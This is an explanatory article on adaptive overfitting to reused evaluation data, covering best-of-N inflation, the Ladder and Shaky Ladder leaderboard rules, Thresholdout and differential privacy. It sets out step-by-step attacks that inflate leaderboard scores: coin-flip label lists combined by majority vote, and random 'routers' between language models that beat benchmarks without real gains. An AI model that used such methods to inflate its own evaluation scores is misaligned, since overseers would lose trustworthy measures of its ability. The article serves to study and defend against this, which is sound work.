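# Adaptive overfitting to shared human evaluations of AI systems

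## What human checks measure and how repeated use biases them

Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of a test score that arises when developers use earlier scores from the same test to choose their systems. The chosen system looks better on that test than it would on new questions of the same kind. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gave a general theory of this statistical problem for all of empirical science. It is a serious problem for AI evaluations that rest on human judgment, because new judgments are expensive and many developers end up sharing a small supply. The term *human check* covers all such judgments, including a visitor's vote between two chatbot answers, a professional's grade for a piece of work, an answer key that experts wrote in advance, and the finding of an outside assessor who examines a model.

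Suppose a hospital group pays specialists to read 1,000 case histories and record a diagnosis for each. Five companies build diagnostic systems but never see the histories or the diagnoses. Each company submits its system, and the group runs it on all 1,000 cases and reports only the percentage on which it agreed with the specialists. Company A gets 50%, changes how its system weighs laboratory results, gets 51.4% and keeps the change. Company B reads about the change and tries something similar. After a year, the group has reported several hundred scores, and every remaining system consists largely of changes that were kept because they raised a score. The best score is now 58%. Although the diagnoses are still secret, nobody can tell from the score how much of the rise would carry over to the next 1,000 patients.

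The recorded diagnoses form a *pool*, the limited set of human checks against which the group scores systems. The pool's size is *n*, here 1,000. Each use of the pool to score one system is a *query*, and *k* is the number of queries. Because the group withholds the cases from developers and uses them only for scoring, the pool is also a *holdout*. A query is *adaptive* if someone used earlier results from the same pool to choose the system. Company A's second query was adaptive, and so was Company B's, although B had learned only from A's result.

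### Why the supply is small

Using a new pool for every query would avoid the bias from repeated use, but it costs too much. Professionals who compared pieces of work for *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on tasks from paid occupations, needed more than an hour per comparison. For *EuroExec* (2026), a test of judgment on executive decisions, experts spent over 4,000 hours evaluating six models on 413 questions, or more than an hour and a half per answer. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that labelling by expert oncologists can cost up to 500 dollars an hour. At one case an hour, the hospital group's pool would cost half a million dollars. Simple labels are far cheaper. Crowdworkers in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) labelled short texts at about £0.41 per text, with three labels on each.

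Developers can replace human graders with a language model, with mixed results. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%). In *EuroExec*, AI judges missed critical information and did not reproduce the human assessments. Developers therefore keep reusing the same few human checks for the harder kinds of judgment.

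### The error in one score

The hospital group has little interest in these 1,000 patients as such, whose diagnoses it already has. It wants to know how often the system would agree with specialists over all the cases it might have drawn. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts this formally: the questions in a test are a random draw from an unseen "super-population", and the score estimates the average over that population. Call the true rate of agreement *p*. For yes/no results, the typical distance between the score and *p*, the standard error, is

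$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is largest at *p* = 0.5, where 1,000 verdicts give √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points. Roughly 95% of the time, the score will land within 3.1 points of the true value. The error shrinks only with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many verdicts. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows that a standard error of one point takes 2,500 examples, and that 95% confidence of being within one point takes 10,000.

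Those figures assume that the verdicts are independent, which they often are not. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Human graders produce the same kind of clustering. If 20 specialists each judge 50 cases, and verdicts from the same specialist correlate at 0.05, the standard error for 1,000 verdicts rises from 1.6 to about 2.9 points. The 1.6 figure is therefore closer to a best case than a typical one. For fewer than a few hundred items, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars based on the normal curve.

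### Picking the best of twenty

An error of 1.6 points raises a score as often as it lowers it, but reporting only the highest of several scores biases the result upward. A company might make 20 variants of its system that differ only in ways that don't affect accuracy, so that each has a true rate of exactly 50%. Their scores scatter around 50%, and the company reports the highest, which is best-of-N selection with N = 20. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which here is 1.87 × 1.58 = 2.95 points. The company can therefore expect to publish a score of about 53% for a system that is right half the time, without misreporting anything.

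The inflation grows slowly with the number of variants tried. It is 1.8 points with five variants, 4.0 with 100, and 5.1 with 1,000. A pool four times as large would halve each figure.

Readers who look at the top entry on a public leaderboard make the same selection as a company that picks the best of 20 variants. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect by repeatedly redrawing tasks from the leaderboard's own data and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks with 173 entries, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues note that keeping the tasks private does not reduce this bias, because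 it comes from sampling noise alone.

If 173 equally good entries had made independent errors on those 500 tasks, the expected inflation would have been nearly 5 points. One reason for the gap is that the entries differ in real ability, so luck has less effect on which one wins. The other is that similar systems fail on the same tasks, so an unusually hard or easy sample shifts all their scores together without putting any one ahead. If the errors of any two variants correlate at ρ, the winner's expected lead is multiplied by √(1−ρ), so for ρ = 0.5 the 2.95 points become 2.1.

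It is hard for outsiders to tell how similar variants are in practice. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the assumed correlation. In one family of fine-tuned models, they measured a correlation of 0.90 across all test items pooled, but only 0.46 for the composite score used to rank models on the leaderboard. The lower figure is the relevant one, and at that correlation most of the inflation remains. When each variant collects its own votes, as private variants do on the voting site Chatbot Arena, the variants' chance errors are less correlated, so their similarity reduces the inflation even less.

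### A guarantee for systems fixed in advance

Expected inflation describes the average case. An organiser who wants a guarantee can get one, provided that the developers commit themselves early. The argument has two parts, and both Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, and Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, set it out. First comes an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For one system, chosen without any knowledge of the pool, the probability that its score misses the true rate by *t* or more is at most

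$$2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Next comes the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities. For *k* systems the sum is 2*k*·exp(−2*nt*²). Set this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solve for *t*. With probability at least 1 − δ, all *k* scores lie within

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the truth at the same time. Take 1,000 verdicts, 20 systems and a 5% risk. Then 2*k*/δ is 800, its natural logarithm is 6.68, and √(6.68/2,000) is 0.058. All 20 scores are within 5.8 points, the highest included, so the guarantee covers best-of-20 selection among variants that the company had fixed beforehand.

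The same formula gives a margin of 4.3 points for a single system and 7.3 points for 1,000 systems. Scoring 1,000 systems, fifty times as many as in the example, widens the margin by only 1.5 points because the formula uses the logarithm of *k*. A large test set can score far more systems. Mania and colleagues calculated that the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, would be enough to score 257,397 models to within one point with 95% confidence, if all the models had the typical accuracy of 75.6%. They used exact probabilities; Hoeffding's inequality, which is cruder, would give about 550 models.

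The formula gives a weaker guarantee for small pools. By 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores against one private set of 100 tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The contestants had not fixed all their entries before the first score came out, but even if they had, the formula's error bound would be at least 25 points.

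### What changes when a system depends on earlier answers

Hoeffding's inequality treats the 1,000 results as random draws, each with the same chance *p* of success. This assumption holds for Company A's first version because its engineers had never had any contact with the pool, so the version was no better fitted to these cases than to any others.

Now the company tries its change to the laboratory results. Suppose exactly one of the two versions, old or new, is right on 100 of the 1,000 cases, and the change does as much harm as good in the population at large. The expected split is 50 to 50, but in this pool the new version is right on 57 of those cases and the old version on 43. That net gain of 14 cases raises the score from 50% to 51.4%. The company keeps the new version as a candidate because of chance differences between this pool and the population, and would have dropped it had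 the split gone the other way.

The third version builds on the second and inherits most of the 57 lucky cases, so its score starts above its true rate before the company has tested anything new. The company then keeps the next change if it also scores well by luck. The results are no longer fair draws for the system under test, because earlier results from the same pool influenced which system the company built. The union bound fails for the same reason. It requires a list of *k* systems that someone could have written down before drawing the cases, and the third version could not be on that list because its design depends on the second score.

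Making the list longer repairs the proof. Hardt and Recht explain that if a developer reacts to scores by a fixed rule, the systems that could result form a tree. A score on 1,000 cases takes one of 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000 correct. Each value could lead to a different second version, each of those to 1,001 different third versions, and so on. The tree depends only on the developer's rule, so it is fixed before anyone draws the cases, and the union bound applies to every system in it. But over 20 rounds the tree can hold up to about 1,001²⁰ systems. Using that number for *k* raises the guaranteed error for 1,000 verdicts from 5.8 points to about 27.

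Twenty ordinary submissions should not be expected to inflate a score by 27 points, because that figure allows for every reaction the developer might have had, including many that no engineer would choose. For systems fixed in advance, the error grows like √(ln *k*/*n*). For adaptive ones, the guarantee grows roughly like √(*k*/*n*), a rate that a deliberate attack with random guesses can reach. Dwork and colleagues express the difference as *sample complexity*, the number of checks needed to keep all reported scores within a stated error. With plain averages, this number grows with the logarithm of the number of queries when the queries are fixed in advance, and in direct proportion to the number of queries when they are adaptive. The textbook alternative is to use a fresh part of the pool for each query, which for 20 queries leaves 50 verdicts apiece and a standard error of 7 points.

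Twenty rounds is also a modest number now that software rewrites a model's instructions, scores the result and tries again without human involvement. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, point out that test items used in this way become part of the search that produces the system. The winning score then shows which candidate did best on those items, but not how well it will do on new ones.

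### Three kinds of lost validity, and contamination

Inflated scores have other causes, which call for other remedies. *Narrow tuning* produces gains that are real for one population of prompts and graders but do not carry over to other uses. Suppose that all 1,000 case histories come from one hospital, whose doctors use their own abbreviations, and that a company teaches its system to read those abbreviations. The system does get better at diagnosing that hospital's patients. Hardt and Recht explain that the statistical theory covers performance on more data from the same source, not on data from other sources.

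*Proxy overoptimization* increases what graders reward without improving what the grades are meant to measure. Suppose the specialists grade written diagnostic reports instead of recording diagnoses in advance, and they tend to approve reports that sound thorough and confident. A company can then raise its approval rate by making every report longer and more confident, whether or not its diagnosis is correct. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Hardt (2025) cites in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* as a caution against putting a statistical measure under competitive pressure.

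*Contamination* means that test items have leaked into a system's training data, for instance because someone posted the case histories online. The system can then recall answers instead of working them out. Contamination requires access to the items and can inflate even the first score, whereas adaptive overfitting requires only a series of scores. Keeping the items secret therefore protects against contamination but not against adaptive overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) stresses that adaptive reuse remains a problem on a hidden test set that no model has trained on.

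In the made-up figures below, every system starts from a true 50%.

| Cause of the rise | Score on the shared pool | Score on fresh checks from the same population | Does the fresh sample reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | 54% | 50% | Yes |
| Narrow tuning | 60% | 60% | No; cases from other hospitals would (50%) |
| Proxy overoptimization | 60% approval | 60% approval | No; biopsy results would (50% of diagnoses correct) |
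| Contamination | 70% | 50% | Yes, if the new cases have not leaked too |

A drop in scores on fresh checks may therefore come from adaptive overfitting, from contamination, or from differences between the new and old cases that remain despite efforts to match them. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two collections of labelled images, accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and by 3–15% on CIFAR-10. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes these drops largely to such differences in the data, and little to adaptive overfitting.

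Fresh checks are also noisy. A new sample of 1,000 verdicts has a standard error of 1.6 points. A company's 3-point gain from picking the best of 20 variants is less than two standard errors, so a single fresh sample of that size could easily miss it.

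## Climbing a contest leaderboard with random guesses

Kaggle is a company that hosts machine-learning contests. In a typical contest, contestants can download the test items but not their labels, and a submission is a list of guessed labels. Kaggle splits the hidden labels into two parts. One part produces the scores on a public leaderboard while the contest runs, and the other decides the final ranking after it closes. Contestants query the public part repeatedly, so their submissions can adapt to it. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) showed that a contestant can climb such a leaderboard without looking at any of the test items, and proposed a rule for publishing scores that makes this much harder.

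### The attack

Suppose every label is 0 or 1, and *n* of them lie behind the public leaderboard. The attack has four steps:

1. Fill in *k* lists of labels by flipping a coin for each item, and submit them all.
2. Read off the scores. About half will be above 50%.
3. Keep the lists that scored above 50% and throw the others away.
4. For each item, take the label that most of the kept lists give it, and submit the result.

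Only the last submission depends on earlier scores. The other *k* could have been chosen before the contest began, so a single adaptive submission causes all the overfitting.

A normal approximation gives the size of the effect. With 4,000 public labels and 400 coin-flip lists, each list's score has a standard error of 0.79 points around 50%. The roughly 200 lists that score above 50% are kept, and on average they are right on about 50.63% of the public labels. On any one item, about 101.3 of the 200 votes will be correct on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1 votes. The correct label wins if it gets more than 100 votes, which happens about 57% of the time. The final list therefore scores about 57% on the public leaderboard, nine standard errors above chance, while the best single list among the 400 would score only about 52.3%.

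The edge of each kept list shrinks like 1/√*n*, because scores vary less on a larger pool. Voting multiplies that edge by a factor that grows like √*k*, so apparent accuracy rises above 50% by an amount of order √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt's theorem gives this rate with probability at least 2/3. The later paper *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) contains a proof and a short program. The program also uses the discarded lists by reversing every label in them, so a list that was right 49.4% of the time becomes right 50.6% of the time. With all 400 lists voting, the estimate rises from 57% to about 60%.

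True accuracy stays at 50% throughout, because the attacker chose the lists by their scores on the public labels, and on every other item the kept lists are still random guesses. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which were used for the leaderboard. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. Averaged over five runs, the public score became strongly inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

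The attack is weaker when each item has many possible labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that in the worst case the number of queries needed to inflate accuracy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of labels. They also attacked ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images and 1,000 possible labels. Their best attack used an existing model to narrow each image down to its most likely labels, and it inflated accuracy by about 3% after 5,000 queries. The example above had the same ratio of queries to items, but the gain was 7 points. Pools of human checks often lack this protection because yes/no verdicts and votes between two answers have only two outcomes.

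A contestant can do a mild version of this by accident if he merges whichever of his submissions scored best. Feldman and colleagues point out that a weighted vote over earlier submissions resembles boosting and other common ways of combining models. They think a well-meaning practitioner is less likely to carry out the more elaborate attacks on many-label tests by accident.

### Why rounding the scores does little

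When Blum and Hardt wrote, Kaggle protected its public leaderboard mainly by limiting how often contestants could resubmit. It also rounded scores, typically to five decimal places. With 4,000 labels, a single label changes the score by 0.00025, which is still visible after rounding. A patient contestant could change one guess at a time and see from the score whether the change was right.

Coarser rounding prevents that, but the majority vote still works. Blum and Hardt's theorem requires only that each published score be within 1/√*n* of the exact one, which for 4,000 labels is 1.58 points. Suppose the leaderboard rounds to steps of that size and shows only 50%, 51.6%, 53.2% and so on. A coin-flip list then appears better than chance if its exact score is above 50.8%, as about 63 of the 400 lists will. A majority vote among those 63 scores about 57.6%, slightly more than before, because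 the rounding removes the lists with the smallest edge. In the simulation, too, a leaderboard with this rounding remained more inflated than one that used Blum and Hardt's rule.

Rounding to the nearest 5 points would stop this version of the attack, since hardly any coin-flip list reaches 52.5%. But it would also often hide a real 2-point improvement from an honest contestant.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's rule, the Ladder, publishes few scores instead of blurring all of them. The organiser picks a step size η and treats each submission as follows:

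1. Compute its score on the pool.
2. If the score is more than η above the best score published so far, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

If the step is 2 points and the published best is 70%, a submission that scores 71.5% leaves the published best unchanged, while one that scores 72.6% raises it to 72%.

Against the Ladder, the attacker learns only which lists set a new record. Records are rare, and among 400 independent coin-flip scores, an average of 6.6 beat every earlier score, even when no minimum margin is required. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to this rule by keeping only the lists that set records. In their simulation, the published score then stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of *k* random lists, so the majority vote added little to the ordinary best-of-N inflation.

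The Ladder aims at a weaker goal than an accurate score for every submission. Let *p*ᵢ be the true accuracy of submission *i*, and *R*ₜ the score on display after *t* submissions. The *leaderboard error* is

$$\max_{1\le t\le k}\;\Bigl|\max_{1\le i\le t}p_i-R_t\Bigr|$$

The leaderboard error is the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt settled for this measure because, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can keep every score accurate for many more than *n*² adaptive submissions. The Ladder avoids that limit because it doesn't give most submissions a score of their own.

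### Counting the possible histories

The proof makes the union bound valid again by applying it to the whole tree of possible systems from the previous section. With 4,000 labels, rounding scores to the nearest 1.58 points cuts the branches in each round from 4,001 to about 64. But the tree still branches in every round, and the logarithm of its size falls only by half.

Under the Ladder most rounds do not add a branch. To reconstruct everything a contestant has seen, it is enough to list the submissions at which the display changed, together with the new score each time. Each change raises the display by at least η and the display cannot pass 100%, so there are at most about 1/η changes. For each one there are *k* possible positions and about 1/η possible values. Blum and Hardt's exact count is at most

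$$\left(\frac{4k}{\eta}\right)^{1/\eta+2}$$

histories. The number of submissions now appears in the base and no longer in the exponent. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound over this smaller tree show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the leaderboard error is no more than

$$\eta+\sqrt{\frac{(1/\eta+2)\ln(4k/\eta)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term grows with the step size, because the displayed score can lag behind the best submission's score by a whole step. Smaller steps permit more changes, which enlarges the tree and therefore the second term. The two terms balance when η is of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), and the leaderboard error is then of the same order.

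The Ladder's guarantee is loose for a pool of realistic size. With 4,000 labels, 400 submissions and a 5% risk, the best step is 7 or 8 points and the error bound is about 22 points. The same argument gives a bound of more than 60 points for exact scores, which is too large to be useful. The Ladder's advantage is clearer as the number of submissions grows. With 400,000 submissions instead of 400, its bound rises only to 26 points.

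No publishing rule can guarantee an error below order √(log *k*/*n*) for *k* submissions scored on *n* labels, even if contestants fix every submission in advance. Blum and Hardt prove this using a case where one submission is slightly better than the rest. Unless its lead is at least of that order, some other submission is likely to look just as good by luck, and nobody can tell from the labels which is better. Ignoring logarithms, halving the error takes four times as many labels at the lower bound and eight times as many under the Ladder's guarantee.

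### A margin that sets itself, and a real contest

An organiser can hardly know the right step size before a contest starts, so Blum and Hardt added a parameter-free version. It compares each new submission with the previous best item by item and publishes the new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. This margin shrinks as the leading entries become more alike. It is about 1.1 points if the two submissions differ in correctness on 2,000 of 4,000 items, and about 0.5 points if they differ on 400.

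This version publishes scores to the nearest 1/*n*, much more finely than the original. The finer rounding adds little to the size of the tree, which depends far more on how often the displayed score changes than on how many digits it has. The test is lenient, roughly equivalent to a significance level of 0.15. Blum and Hardt call it mainly heuristic, because submissions depend on earlier scores and the rule doesn't correct for repeated testing.

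Blum and Hardt took the files of a real Kaggle contest, Photo Quality Prediction, and reran 1,785 of its 1,830 submissions, from 200 teams, through the parameter-free Ladder. According to KDnuggets' *Competition* (2011), contestants had to predict whether a human evaluator would mark a photo album as "good", using only data such as captions, image dimensions and approximate location. The prize was 5,000 dollars. The public leaderboard used 3,600 of the 12,000 test items.

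The rankings barely changed. On the private leaderboard, sixth and eighth place swapped and the rest of the top ten stayed the same. On the public one, fifth, sixth and seventh place changed order. These differences were well within the noise. When Blum and Hardt compared the leading public submission with each of the next nine on the private labels, only those ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from it after correction for multiple tests.

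This result shows that the Ladder did no harm to an ordinary contest. It is weak evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting, because there was hardly any to prevent. Public scores were, if anything, slightly worse than private ones, apparently because the public part happened to contain more hard items.

### What the Ladder withholds

A contestant whose submission falls short of the margin learns only that it fell short, not whether it was half a point better than the record or ten points worse. Real gains still accumulate because the rule compares each submission with the last published best, so three improvements of 0.4 points together clear a margin of 1 point. But the contestant can't tell which of the three helped. A research team that wants to know the effect of each change needs a score for each one, and one way to provide those scores is to add noise to every answer. For leaderboards,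 Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) reports that the Ladder is more accurate than adding noise.

The basic rule also tracks only the best score. To produce a full ranking, an organiser can run a separate Ladder for each rank or for each team, though the latter assumes that nobody competes under several accounts.

Blum and Hardt suggested that the Ladder might explain why reused test sets often remain reliable. If developers check a test score only to see whether their latest system clearly beats the previous best, they are unknowingly following the Ladder's rule. Allouah and Duchi tested how much protection this gives on four language-model benchmarks. Their attacker had no list of labels to fill in, so it built "routers" that send each question to one of two existing models at random. Where one model answers better than the other, a router has an even chance of picking the better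 answer. The attacker saw a score only when a router set a new record, and it finally combined the record-setting routers by majority vote.

Even this restricted feedback was often enough for the attack to succeed. The attack used 2,048 routers on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, with 250 trials per benchmark. On average, the final router beat every real model on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. The rate ranged from 0.8% on HELM Lite to 76% on LiveBench. These leaderboards published any new record, however narrow. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate there fell from 56% to 8.4%. Much of the protection therefore comes from the required margin, and developers who celebrate every tenth of a point are not following the Ladder's rule. Allouah and Duchi also found that protection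 can weaken further when a leaderboard supports several rankings at once.

### The Shaky Ladder

Random guesses fail against the Ladder because they soon stop beating the previous best score. Hardt found a way around this for an attacker who already knows some of the labels. Suppose she knows 1,000 of the 4,000. In her first submission, she deliberately gets those 1,000 wrong and guesses the other 3,000 at random. In each later submission, she corrects another 100 of the known labels, which adds 2.5 points, and makes new random guesses for the other 3,000. Nearly every submission then beats the previous best by the required margin. She subtracts the known labels' share of the score to learn how well the random guesses did. She can do this only ten times before the known labels run out, though correcting fewer labels each time would allow more attempts.

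Hardt used this shifted attack to prove a limit on rules whose published scores stay within 1/(2√*n*) (one standard error for a score of 50%) of the exact scores. No such rule, including both versions of the Ladder, can reduce the leaderboard error faster than *n*^(−1/3) as the pool grows.

His remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to the comparison with the previous best and to any score it publishes. The noise limits how much anyone can learn about a single label from the published scores, and a theorem from differential privacy turns that limit into a bound on overfitting. The noise required depends mainly on the number of published improvements, which the margin keeps small, and only weakly on the number of submissions. The error falls like *n*^(−2/5), ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many labels, versus eight times for the original Ladder.

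Hardt's simulations tested the noise against the ordinary majority-vote attack, with every answer visible. Noise three times as large as the chance variation in a coin-flip list's score, or about 2.4 points for 4,000 labels, mostly neutralised the attack. This was less noise than his theorem calls for, and it led him to conjecture that the true rate might be *n*^(−1/2), the same as for submissions fixed in advance. He also showed that a proof would be hard to find, because any improvement on *n*^(−2/5) would also improve on the best methods then known for answering adaptive queries in general. Allouah and Duchi's 2026 method for several rankings gives the same exponent of 2/5 when there is only one ranking.

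## Adding noise to answers from a reused test set

The Ladder keeps the top score on a leaderboard accurate, but most submissions never get their own score. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout that returns a number for each query. The organiser releases information from the hidden data only when necessary, and adds random noise to what is released.

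### Thresholdout step by step

Their algorithm, Thresholdout, needs two sets of labelled items: a training set that developers may study freely and a holdout that the organiser keeps hidden. In the hospital example, the group would publish 1,000 further cases with their diagnoses and keep the original 1,000 secret. The organiser chooses a threshold *T*, a noise scale σ and a budget *B*, and shifts the threshold by a random amount. Each query then goes through these steps:

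1. If the budget is zero, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the system's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
3. Add fresh random noise to the threshold. If the two averages differ by no more than the result, return the training average.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout average plus noise, take one from the budget, and draw a new random shift for the threshold.

All the noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is σ for the released score, 2σ for the lasting shift in the threshold and 4σ for the fresh noise in step 3.

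Suppose *T* is 4 points and the budget is 10. Company A's system is right on 61% of the published cases and 59% of the hidden ones. The company gets back 61%, which it could have computed itself, and learns only that the hidden score is close to that. Company B has tuned its system to get 74% of the published cases right, but the system gets only 58% of the hidden ones. Company B receives its hidden score with noise added, such as 58.6%, and the budget falls to 9.

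Without the noise on the threshold, a company could change its training score in small steps, note when the reply switches, and work out the exact hidden score.

The training set only supplies a candidate answer here, and Dwork and colleagues' guarantee also holds for candidates from any other source. An organiser with a pool of human grades could take a language model's grades as candidates and use up budget only where the human grades differ. A one-sided version uses up budget only when the candidate is too high.

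### Why differential privacy protects validity

Thresholdout satisfies *differential privacy*, a condition that computer scientists devised to protect people's records in databases. Take any two pools *S* and *S*′ that differ in one item. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible answers *O*,

$$\Pr[M(S)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')\in O]$$

A looser version adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side. Changing one diagnosis out of 1,000 moves a score by at most 0.1 points. If the organiser adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1 point, that change makes any published answer at most e^0.1, or about 1.1, times as likely, so an observer can hardly tell from the answer what the diagnosis was.

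*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) describes two properties that make this condition useful against overfitting. One is that nothing computed from private answers can depend more strongly on a single item than the answers themselves do, so the organiser doesn't need to know how the companies choose their next systems. The other is that if each of *k* answers is ε-private, the whole series is at worst *k*ε-private.

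To see how this limits inflation, suppose the hospital group replaces patient 17 with a new patient before the companies begin. Because the answers are private, the probability of ending the year with any given system changes by at most a factor of e^ε. Patient 17's data now plays no part in producing the final system, so the system's chance of being right about him is its true accuracy. When he does belong to the pool, that chance is therefore at most e^ε times the true accuracy. The same holds for every other patient, and so for the expected score as a whole. If the final systems have a true accuracy of 50%, their expected score is at most 50.5% with ε = 0.01 for the whole year, and at most 55.3% with ε = 0.1.

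This argument was already folklore, and it covers only the average error. Dwork and colleagues proved in their first paper on the subject that large errors are also rare. By Bayes' rule, if a series of answers doubles the plausibility of one pool, those answers are twice as likely with that pool as they are on average across pools. Privacy limits how fast this likelihood can change from pool to pool.

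The limit is much tighter than it looks. With 1,000 items and a total ε of 0.01, changing every item in turn could multiply the likelihood by e^10, or about 22,000, but such large deviations are very improbable for randomly drawn items. A formula in the holdout paper limits the chance of a badly wrong score for the chosen system to 1.6 times the chance for a system chosen independently, plus 5 percentage points. In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Bassily, Nissim and Smith (2015) later gave a simpler proof with better constants and extended it to other kinds of query.

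The problem with a small pool is how much noise it needs. To give a single answer with ε = 0.01 on 1,000 checks, the organiser must add Laplace noise with a scale of 10 points.

### An experiment with 10,000 useless variables

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on synthetic data with 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items. Each item had 10,000 numerical variables and a label of +1 or −1, all drawn at random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst computed each variable's correlation with the label on both sets and kept the variables whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least one standard error from zero. The analyst then built a classifier in which the kept variables with the largest training correlations voted on the label.

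With an ordinary holdout and 500 variables, the reported accuracy was inflated to over 63%. About 5% of useless variables pass such a filter by luck, or roughly 500 out of 10,000. Each has a holdout correlation of about 0.015 in the favoured direction, and a majority vote of 500 such variables is about 63% accurate on the holdout. This is the majority-vote attack from the Kaggle example, except that the analyst was following a common recipe for building a classifier and wasn't trying to cheat.

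With Thresholdout, the analyst learned almost nothing about individual variables from the holdout. Each correlation had a standard error of 0.01, so the training and holdout values seldom differed by more than the threshold of 0.04, and Thresholdout usually returned the training value she already had. Her classifier still overfitted the training set, but Thresholdout reported its accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues ran the experiment 100 times.

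They also made 20 of the variables weakly informative. Someone who knew which 20 could have predicted the label correctly about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the noise had not hidden the real pattern.

### What *k* adaptive queries cost

An organiser who uses a fresh part of the pool for each of *k* queries needs about 1/α² checks per query, or *k*/α² in total, to keep every answer within α of the truth, ignoring constants and logarithms. Reusing the whole pool and giving exact averages does not reduce this total in the worst case. Exact answers are even more dangerous if a query can give items fractional values, because one answer of unlimited precision can encode the entire dataset (*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, 2026).

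Noise reduces the dependence to √*k*. The privacy losses of separate answers partly cancel, so the total for *k* answers grows roughly like √*k* and not like *k*. With *n* checks and a total allowance of ε, each answer needs noise of about √*k*/(*n*ε). To keep overfitting below α, the organiser must set ε to about α. The noise must also stay below α, and solving for *n* gives

$$n\approx\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\alpha^2}$$

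For a hundred times as many queries, splitting needs a hundred times as many checks and noise needs ten times as many.

This formula was the best general result for about a decade. In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues reduced the number of checks needed to about √*k*/α + 1/α² in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*. This nearly matches the known lower bound, and they verified their results in the proof-checking language Lean. For 400 queries and an error of 5 points, the old formula gives 8,000 checks and the new one gives 800. Constants and logarithmic factors would raise both numbers.

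Their method divides the sample into a short chain of blocks. It answers queries with a weighted average of the items in the first block, then uses the second block to check the first, the third to check the second, and so on. When two neighbouring blocks disagree, the method changes their weights to bring their predictions closer together. Each correction reduces the need for later ones. Blocks further up the chain need fewer corrections, so they reveal little and can stay accurate with a modest number of items.

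Organisers can also save data by limiting how often developers react to scores. If the hospital group accepts submissions in four batches and reports scores only after each batch closes, it needs four fresh parts of the pool, however many systems each batch contains. With 25 systems per batch and 250 checks per part, all 100 scores are within 12.9 points of their true values with 95% confidence. Splitting the same 1,000 checks among 100 separate queries would leave ten for each and widen the margin to 64 points. Dwork and colleagues have a method that needs data in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the organiser doesn't know where one round ends and the next begins. It uses up data only for rounds in which adaptivity causes overfitting.

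### The limit near *n*² queries

For a fixed error α, adding noise lets an organiser answer on the order of *n*² adaptive queries. No efficient method can do much better in general. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved a limit of slightly more than *n*³ queries, and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to order *n*².

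In both proofs, an analyst knows the population but not which items the organiser drew from it. She uses the organiser's answers to identify nearly all of those items. Then she asks a query whose average on them is far from its average in the population, and the organiser cannot answer it correctly.

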